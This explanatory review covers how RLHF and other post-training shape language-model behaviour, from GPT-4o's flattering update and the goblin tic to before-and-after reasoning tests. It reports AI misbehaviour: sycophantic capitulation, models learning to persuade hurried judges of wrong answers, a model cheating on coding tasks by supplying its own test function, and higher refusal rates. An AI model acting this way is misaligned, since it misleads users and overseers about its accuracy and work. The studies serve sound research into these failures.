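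Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause of sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five AI assistants on four kinds of task and found sycophancy in all of them. For example, the assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, and dropped correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the human preference data, because finding sycophancy in finished assistants doesn't show which stage of training produced it. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such answers higher too. Optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. The team concluded that human preferences probably explain part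 of the sycophancy.

Even a small bias in the data can have this effect. If raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a reward 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.05, a model that started out agreeing with users half the time would agree 98% of the time at the optimum. With β at 0.25, it would agree 69% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum and real reward models don't fit raters exactly, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this amplification formally and derives a correction to the reward that penalises unwarranted agreement.

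More recent measurements complicate the idea that preferences are the whole cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that early studies had found sycophancy in pretrained models. To trace its origin, they tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models and versions saved after SFT and after preference training. They measured how firmly each model held its answer and how far a user's claim moved it. They also varied who made the claim and how reliable that person was supposed to be.

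Experiments have found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One is capitulation, in which a model abandons its answer when the user objects. It was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned confident answers as often as uncertain ones. This is hard to explain as reasonable open-mindedness, since an objection should do more to change an uncertain answer than a confident one.

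"Every post-trained version" appears to include those that had only been through SFT, in which case RLHF can't be the sole source of capitulation. The example conversations used in SFT may be enough to teach a model that assistants give way to users. Preference training could still strengthen the habit, though many open models use DPO instead of RLHF for that stage. There is good evidence that post-training as a whole increases capitulation, but weaker evidence on how much RLHF contributes.

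Researchers also measure sycophancy in five main ways, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), which notes that studies don't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This criticism matters more for praise and emotional support, where researchers can disagree about how much is too much, than for giving in to users on questions with a right answer, where the model's mistake is clear whatever the user thinks. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 showed that users do notice extreme cases.

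### Convincing answers that are wrong

If raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, RLHF rewards answers that seem correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests how this affects people judging the answers. The researchers used programming problems and questions about long passages, and gave judges 3 to 10 minutes for each. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

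RLHF made answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The model learned this from an ordinary reward for approval, without being told to deceive anyone, because persuading a hurried judge was easier than solving the problem.

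The researchers also ran a version with a perfect reward. The model got credit on the reading questions only for a correct answer, and on the programming problems only if its program passed every test. This is RLVR, although the paper calls it RLHF with an "oracle" reward. Correctness went up, while human approval rose slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the model explained its answers, so judges often found its explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

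The same general method produced more persuasive errors with one reward and more correct answers with the other, so comparing the two versions helps separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of the reward. For these two tasks, the comparison also supports A, the claim that RLHF did not produce the capability in question, since optimising for approval did not make the model better at them. The finding may depend on the time limit, though. Judges with longer to check would presumably catch more mistakes, and a reward model trained on their choices would then be less likely to score confident errors highly.

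### Rewarding honesty and caution directly

Developers can also reward a trait they want instead of hoping that raters will prefer it. In an OpenAI experiment reported in June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They had a language model write conversations to test these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one example, a user asks for an immediate software update to hundreds of working robots just to make their lights brighter for a visitor, and a good answer has to suggest something safer.

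Each conversation in this experiment came with written criteria for a good answer, and the training rewarded the model for meeting them. These criteria still reflect human choices about what to reward, but no reward model learned from people's preferences between answers. The results are therefore evidence about how reinforcement learning changes behaviour, and only indirectly about RLHF.

The trait model's training data was 5% trait conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. The baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same compute on the standard data alone. On new conversations of the kind used in training, the trait model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The more important test was a set of 53 independently built evaluations covering deception, safety, health advice and similar topics. The trait model did better on 44 of them, and its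 average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. After the team corrected for this, 30 improvements and 3 declines remained significant. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training.

Two further experiments tested how far the effect spread. In one, all the trait conversations were about health, but the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. For example, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In the other, the team left out health and science conversations and still saw gains on health evaluations. The model had apparently learned something more general than answers about medicine.

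In the most informative comparison, a third model trained on the same 5% of conversations but was rewarded instead for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant gain over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait model improved significantly on seven. Because both models trained on the same prompts, this is strong evidence that the reward produced the change. It also suggests that rewarding helpfulness doesn't automatically make a model more honest or cautious.

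The trait model refused more requests than the baseline, which could help explain its better results because a refusal can look like good behaviour on a safety test. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, against 1.5%. But the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team compared only cases where both models answered. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, although the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

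The new behaviour was harder to undo with a prompt. A prompt to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait model still responded to prompts, since one that encouraged good medical advice helped both models about equally.

The team also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and found that the trait model resisted the effects better. For this test, though, they compared it with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that a long run of reinforcement learning on ordinary data might have given the same protection.

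Training for behaviour did not damage the abilities that OpenAI tested. The trait model scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that the training did no harm. Rewards for conduct can affect test scores, perhaps because a more careful model makes fewer avoidable errors. The gains don't show that the model had gained a new capability, since the team compared average scores, not what each model could do given many attempts.

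### Why a trait becomes more common

Nobody intends to reward length or agreement for their own sake, but both tend to occur in answers that get high rewards. Biologists have a similar problem when they ask why a trait spreads through a population, and one of their tools, the Price equation, also works for language models.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to divide a change in a model's average trait level into two parts. Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities of answer y before and after a training step, and let s(y) and s′(y) be the answer's trait scores before and after. The change in the average is then

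Σ q(y) s′(y) − Σ p(y) s(y) = Σ (q(y) − p(y)) s(y) + Σ q(y) (s′(y) − s(y))

The first sum on the right is selection, which comes from changes in how often the model gives each answer. The second is transmission, which comes from changes in each answer's trait score. When the trait is answer length, transmission is zero, because a given text has the same number of words whichever model writes it. Transmission can matter for traits inside the network, since the same text may produce different internal activity after training.

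If 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and a training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely, flattery rises to 30% through selection alone. This would happen even if the reward had nothing to do with flattery and the flattering answers scored well because they were clearer. The paper's title comes from genetics, where a gene is said to hitchhike when it spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

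The researchers tested the equation by training a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. This was RLVR, so it involved no human preferences. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal activity into many simpler components, called features, and tracked these features. In one 20-step run, they held each text's feature scores constant, so that only selection could change the average scores.

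The equation accounted accurately for the changes, but it is true by definition, so the good fit mainly shows that the measurements were sound. The more useful result is that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it later became stronger or weaker. The size and course of the change varied more between features. The model also kept improving at the problems after the features had levelled off, so these features can't account for all of its learning.

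In December 2026, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework is mainly meant to identify which pressures encourage misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

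Trait Selection Decomposition applies to reinforcement learning in general, so it isn't evidence about human preferences in particular. But it could help settle questions that the earlier studies left open. For instance, comparing a model before and after RLHF can show that flattery increased, but not whether raters rewarded the flattery itself or something that came with it, and those two causes call for different remedies.

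### Strength of the evidence

The last column of the table shows whether researchers compared RLHF with SFT alone, or otherwise separated the two.

| Behaviour | Direction of change | Strength of evidence | RLHF isolated from fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that contractors prefer | Large increase | Strong; a second group of contractors agreed | Yes |
| Making up facts when working from a given text | Decrease | Moderate; one developer's study | No; the reported figures compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 |
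| Performance on standard language tests | Mixed; some losses in InstructGPT, mostly gains at Anthropic | Moderate; depends on the training recipe | Partly; adding pretraining text to the RLHF stage reduced the losses |
| Handling unfamiliar inputs | Improvement | Moderate; two kinds of task | Yes |
| Variety of wording | Decrease | Strong; experiments and theory agree | Yes |
| Variety among usable answers | Increase | Limited; depends on the quality standard | Partly; the study also covers other preference methods |
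| Length of answers | Increase | Strong for the models of 2023; less clear for current ones | Yes |
| Giving up a correct answer when a user objects | Increase | Strong for post-training as a whole; weaker for RLHF | No |
| Persuading hurried judges that wrong answers are right | Increase | Moderate; one study with two kinds of task | Yes |
| Honesty, caution and related traits | Improvement on 44 of 53 evaluations | Moderate; broad, but run by the developer | Does not apply; the rewards came from written criteria |

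## Deployed chatbots whose behaviour was traced to a reward

OpenAI has twice reported that a reward used in training gave ChatGPT an unwanted habit. In April 2025 the chatbot began to flatter its users, and later that year it started to mention goblins. Laboratory studies had already found that human preferences can favour flattery, but these two cases concern rewards that a developer used on a product with hundreds of millions of users. Only the flattery case clearly involves human preferences.

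### The flattering update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The training was the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but with several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users.

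The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed the changes had weakened a "primary reward signal" that had been limiting sycophancy.

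OpenAI published no weights, but an example with invented ones shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, flattery lowers the total score by 0.7 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises it by 0.2 points. When the KL penalty is weak, even that small gain can make the model flatter users almost all the time, although both signals score each answer as before.

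The update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, including those for behaviour. Users given the update in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with everyone else's, also seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that the new reward had encouraged.

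OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users soon posted examples of sycophantic replies. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT called a gag business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

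Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. But three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem before the launch. Those statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI didn't count the channel as part of the testing.

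The reporters found that the restored March version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model that way. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If the new signal first appeared in April, it can't explain the March version's flattery. But OpenAI's first statement described user ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way.

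Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, had offered a different explanation, attributing the behaviour to a system message with unintended effects. OpenAI said that Sunday's change to the system prompt removed much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the prompt caused the behaviour, because a prompt can also suppress behaviour learned in training.

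OpenAI later used a reward to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a training signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole drop, but the result is what one would expect if rewards control this trait.

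### The goblins

OpenAI described the other case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, and it didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

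A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and staff found that the "Nerdy" option accounted for 66.7% of the goblin mentions but only 2.5% of all responses. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

Choosing the Nerdy personality gave the model a system prompt that called it an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures. Goblins had become more common in the model's responses from one release to the next, although a playful prompt might produce a few by itself. OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions had caused the increase.

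Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks invite both mentions of goblins and high scores. But playful answers probably mention goblins more often, so the reward may have favoured playfulness and only incidentally favoured goblins, like the hitchhiking traits in the Price equation. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would help show whether the reward favoured the word itself, but OpenAI reported no such test. In either case, training on that reward would make mentions of goblins more common.

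### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. The company therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it.

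The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others. OpenAI thinks its reuse of model-written answers then made the problem worse. The reward made goblins more common in the answers the model wrote during training. When some of those answers became examples for SFT, the model learned to mention goblins even where nothing rewarded it for doing so. It would then mention them more often in the next round. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

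OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. But they rose again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its data. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex an instruction, quoted on Willison's blog, that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant.

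Prompted by the goblin case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used SFT, with no reward, to teach models to say "goblin". When every training example came with the first line of the Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. The model used the word 61.9 percentage points more often under it than on average under other prompts.

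The outcome changed when the team first taught the model the same habit with no system prompt. Across three training prompts, a model without that earlier round mentioned goblins in only 0.4% of its answers under other prompts, compared with 68.0% for a model with it. The earlier round alone had produced 46.4%, so much of the habit was already there, but the later training now strengthened it under all prompts, including those not used in that training.

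If ChatGPT works the same way, the effect of the Nerdy reward would have spread most easily once the default personality already had some tendency to mention goblins. Reused SFT data could have created that tendency, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's first step was reinforcement learning on a far larger model.

Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model that could cheat on programming problems by supplying its own test function. The training prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer. The model never cheated before training, but afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under one that told it not to. This supports OpenAI's claim that a behaviour learned from a reward under one prompt can also appear under others. When the team added a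 KL penalty on answers the model gave without a system prompt, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, and accuracy still improved.

### How far the cases support a causal claim

Outsiders comparing two finished chatbots usually have to guess what the rewards encouraged. OpenAI knew what its rewards were meant to encourage and could measure behaviour in real use. In the goblin case, it also inspected the scores. A reward favoured certain words, which became more common during training and were most common under the prompt where the reward applied. The reward therefore very likely contributed to the increase.

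The evidence about flattery is weaker. OpenAI didn't publish an audit showing that the thumbs signal gave flattering answers higher scores. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined the update's components and blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked, but no figures have been published to support this conclusion.

In both cases, OpenAI reported no training run that left out only the suspect reward, a test that would settle the cause. The A/B test in April compared finished versions that differed in several ways. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered the training data at the same time, so a later decline in goblins wouldn't show which step had worked.

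Outsiders can count how often ChatGPT mentions goblins in a set of answers, but only OpenAI can see the reward scores. Three months after the GPT-4o episode, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. The employees' account of the Slack channel shows that a developer's report can leave out awkward details even when its main explanation is right.

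The cases also differ in how much they reveal about RLHF, because the rewards had different origins.

| Reward | Source of the signal | Is it RLHF? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings, GPT-4o | Human approval, from users | Probably |
| Primary reward signal, GPT-4o | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Sycophancy score, GPT-5 | A score for each answer; OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model assigned it | Unknown |
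| Nerdy personality reward | Not disclosed; it could be human preference, written criteria or a model's judgement | Unknown |

Training on the thumbs ratings was probably RLHF, but OpenAI didn't explain how it turned them into rewards. A new answer has no ratings yet, so the company presumably trained a model to predict them. That would be a reward model fitted to human judgements, although users rated one answer at a time, while the contractors who trained InstructGPT compared several. The goblin case is good evidence that reinforcement learning can spread a habit, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether human preferences played any part in it.

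Both habits concern how ChatGPT talks, and OpenAI didn't report how either reward affected ChatGPT's ability to solve problems. The April update came from a shortlist of the versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, so a model can score well on such tests and still be badly sycophantic. This result is compatible with A, the claim that RLHF did not produce a model's reasoning ability, but is hardly evidence for it.

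## Reasoning tests before and after RLHF

The best-known test of whether RLHF improves reasoning is the before-and-after comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's exam performance seemed to come mainly from pretraining and that RLHF did not significantly affect it. The overall exam scores support this, but the exams are a weak test of long reasoning, and studies of other models have found larger effects, both positive and negative.

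### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI tested the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The exams ranged from the LSAT, which US law schools use for admissions, to three sommelier exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

The prompt gave the base model a fair chance. The example OpenAI published is laid out as an answer key, with five solved questions that each have an explanation before the answer. A model that only continues text will naturally follow the same pattern. For each new question, the model wrote an explanation of up to 512 tokens and then gave a letter, so the test allowed a chain of thought (intermediate text written before the final answer), but only a short one.

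The two averages are nearly equal, but many individual scores are not. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, with changes of up to 13 points.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (competition mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
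| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Medical knowledge self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |

Most of these changes could be due to chance. The 12-point gain on AMC 12 comes from three questions, and the 13-point loss on microeconomics comes from four. OpenAI's average counts every exam equally. Weighting the exams by their number of questions turns the average gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2, which is also negligible.

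The average could still hide a small effect on reasoning. On the nine exams in mathematics, statistics, chemistry and physics, the RLHF model answered 19 more questions correctly out of 398, a gain of almost 5 points. It did slightly worse on the rest. The gain could be due to chance, particularly because these exams were grouped after the scores were known, but the data don't rule out a modest improvement in quantitative reasoning.

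### What the exams could not measure

The hardest reasoning questions were too hard for both models. Each AMC question has five options, so guessing gives 20% on average. On AMC 12, the base model scored 20% and the RLHF model scored 32%. On AMC 10, they scored 28% and 24%. If neither model can do much better than guessing, we can't tell from the test whether RLHF helped. By contrast, both models scored over 96% on AP Biology, which left little room for improvement.

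OpenAI also left out the essays and other free-response questions, because its method for these probably favoured models that follow instructions, which would have been unfair to the base model. The comparison therefore covers only multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is among the options given, and includes no programming.

In this comparison, OpenAI used "RLHF" to mean all of GPT-4's post-training. OpenAI describes adding SFT data and using GPT-4 itself to score some answers against written rules. The result is therefore good evidence that post-training as a whole left the exam average unchanged, but it can't show that RLHF alone had no effect, because gains from one stage could have cancelled losses from another.

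To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, OpenAI added problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM-8K, two standard collections of mathematics problems, to its pretraining data. The base model then scored 92.0% on GSM-8K's test questions when its prompt included five worked solutions, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, without any examples. Because the base model had not been through RLHF, these scores are direct evidence for A, the claim that RLHF did not produce the capability in question. They don't show that a model would learn such skills without data chosen to teach them.

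Outsiders can't check the comparison. OpenAI offered the public only the finished model, and its report gives no details of the training data or method.

### Truthfulness and confidence

Two results in the same report look quite different from the exam average. One is on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the RLHF-trained model correctly chose "yes" rather than the proverb's answer.

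RLHF may have elicited knowledge the base model already had. People write the proverb far more often than they correct it, so a base model could have the correct information and still rate the proverb as the more likely text. RLHF trains the model to prefer the correction. However, OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so part of the gain could come from training on them.

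The other result is about calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 60% probability to each of 100 answers, about 60 of them should be right. GPT-4's base model was very well calibrated on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but the finished model was much less so.

The reweighting formula shows how this can happen without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model gives one option 60% and the other 40%, and the first option is correct on 60% of such questions. If the reward for the first option is 0.1 points higher and β is 0.05, its odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 11:1, and the model now gives it 92%. The model still picks the same answer and is still right 60% of the time, so its exam score doesn't change. OpenAI didn't establish that reweighting was the cause in GPT-4. Such a shift matters to anyone who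 uses a model's confidence to decide when to check its work.

### Small models lost and large models gained

Anthropic's 2022 paper, *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF because its models had no SFT on example answers. Their only fine-tuning before RLHF was light training that taught them to behave as if they had been given a prompt.

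RLHF's effect on accuracy depended on model size. Anthropic tested models on seven sets of questions about general knowledge, school science, common sense and how passages continue. Small models became much less accurate after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters became more accurate when the prompt contained no examples, and stayed about as accurate when it contained a few. One possible reason is that people had compared answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model may have suited large models better.

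For the large models, RLHF helped only when the prompt contained no examples. If it had taught them new knowledge or better reasoning, some of that advantage should have remained when both models saw examples. The more natural reading is that RLHF taught the models what kind of answer a question calls for, which a few examples can also convey. InstructGPT's losses on reading comprehension and translation show that RLHF can also make even a large model perform worse.

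Anthropic's programming experiment was a harder test. The team gave ordinary conversational RLHF, with almost no code in the human comparisons, to models already trained on Python code. The models then wrote functions for HumanEval, and the team ran each function to see whether it worked. RLHF made small models worse and the 52-billion-parameter model better.

Because RLHF tends to make answers less varied, the team worried that its choice of sampling settings would distort the result. They tried ten combinations of settings for each model and used the best one at each sample count. The RLHF model still did better at every count tested, from 1 to 100. Taken alone, this seems to show new capability, because if RLHF had only made the model more consistent, the base model should have caught up when it got 100 tries.

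But prompting the base model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF. The base model already had the ability, and the first prompt had failed to elicit it. A hundred samples from a poor prompt can therefore underestimate a base model, which is a serious problem for any study that relies on pass@k alone. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, where better programming judgement would have been useful.

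### How much a prompt can recover

If a good prompt can match RLHF on programming problems, it may be able to replace other parts of post-training too. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already used prompting as a simple baseline for making models helpful and honest. They found that such modest interventions worked better as models grew and didn't make large models less capable.

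The strongest version of the idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for that later training. *LIMA* used 1,000 prompts and answers for SFT, with varied prompts but a consistent style of answer. The resulting model was good enough to make the hypothesis influential. It showed that a little SFT can produce a useful assistant, but since *LIMA* didn't use RLHF, it doesn't show what RLHF adds.

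In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. One comparison used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, which had been through SFT and RLHF. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

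The base and tuned models differed mostly in words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". They tended to give the same facts. When a user asked about a dog breed, the base model gave the right breed if the answer had already begun with something like "Thank you for asking!" The two models also agreed more as the answer went on. Two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions were trained only with SFT, gave similar results.

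The team then tried replacing tuning with a prompt called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat their tuned versions, including a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters, on a set of 1,000 instructions. The scores covered qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy.

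This is good evidence that much of an assistant's conduct is easy to elicit. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the token comparison helps the base model a lot by having it continue, at every step, what the tuned model has already written. In a 100-token answer, the base model's first choice would have differed about 22 times, and the rest of the answer might have been different after any one of those.

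Counting tokens also gives each one equal weight. A 300-token solution to a mathematics problem could differ from the base model's most likely text at only three tokens and still be correct because of them, if one determines the method and another starts a check of the result. Agreement on the other 297 tokens would be weak evidence of which model could solve the problem.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) makes a similar point about models trained to reason at length. Its literature review accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but it concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier findings suggest. Because those models had training beyond ordinary RLHF, this conclusion limits how far the hypothesis extends to post-training in general, but doesn't show that RLHF taught any model to reason.

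### When people mark the reasoning itself

Human feedback could affect reasoning more if people checked each step of a solution instead of comparing whole answers. Two well-known studies tried this with mathematics problems. People labeled steps as correct or incorrect rather than choosing the answer they preferred, so neither study is RLHF in the narrow sense. But both are relevant to the broader claim that human feedback has little to do with reasoning.

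*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compares two kinds of supervision on GSM-8K: outcome supervision, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, and process supervision, which uses human judgements of the steps. The two produced similar final-answer error rates, but outcome supervision needed less labelling.

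Process supervision improved the reasoning more. A model can reach the right answer through a mistaken argument, such as one with two errors that cancel out. The best earlier system had faulty reasoning in 14.0% of its solutions with a correct final answer, and the DeepMind team reduced this to 3.4%. To do this, they needed either human labels for the steps or a reward model whose scores resembled those labels. Grading only the final answer would miss most of this improvement.

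In some versions, the feedback was used both to train the solver and to choose between its answers. The system with the best final-answer score, 87.3%, which OpenAI lists in its GPT-4 report, was trained with SFT and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The same reward model picked the best of several answers at the end. That model was trained on whether final answers were correct, so the highest score didn't depend on people marking steps.

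OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model learned to predict these labels. It scored a complete solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step could give a long solution a low score.

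The team tested the step-based reward model on 500 problems from MATH, with up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem. Choosing the solution it scored highest gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

The human labels trained only the ranker, which chose among solutions the solver had already written. The solver was a version of GPT-4's base model with extra training on mathematical text and no RLHF, and the team deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to improve it. A model without RLHF could therefore find the answer to at least 78.2% of the problems in 1,860 attempts, and the human labels made it possible to train a ranker to identify correct solutions.

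A good ranker can still be valuable for training. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that rewards for individual steps can make a long solution reachable when a reward for the final answer can't. Human labels for each step can supply these rewards, but they are expensive, and an automatic check costs almost nothing for problems with a known answer.

### RLHF that improved mathematics and code

The models compared so far wrote short explanations or none. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and RLHF can have a large effect on their test scores. The evidence comes from *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters in separate stages and tested them after each one.

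The models started from Qwen3 base models. SFT came first, on data that included solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. RLHF came next, followed by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks in exact instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering.

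| Test | After SFT | After RLHF | After all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
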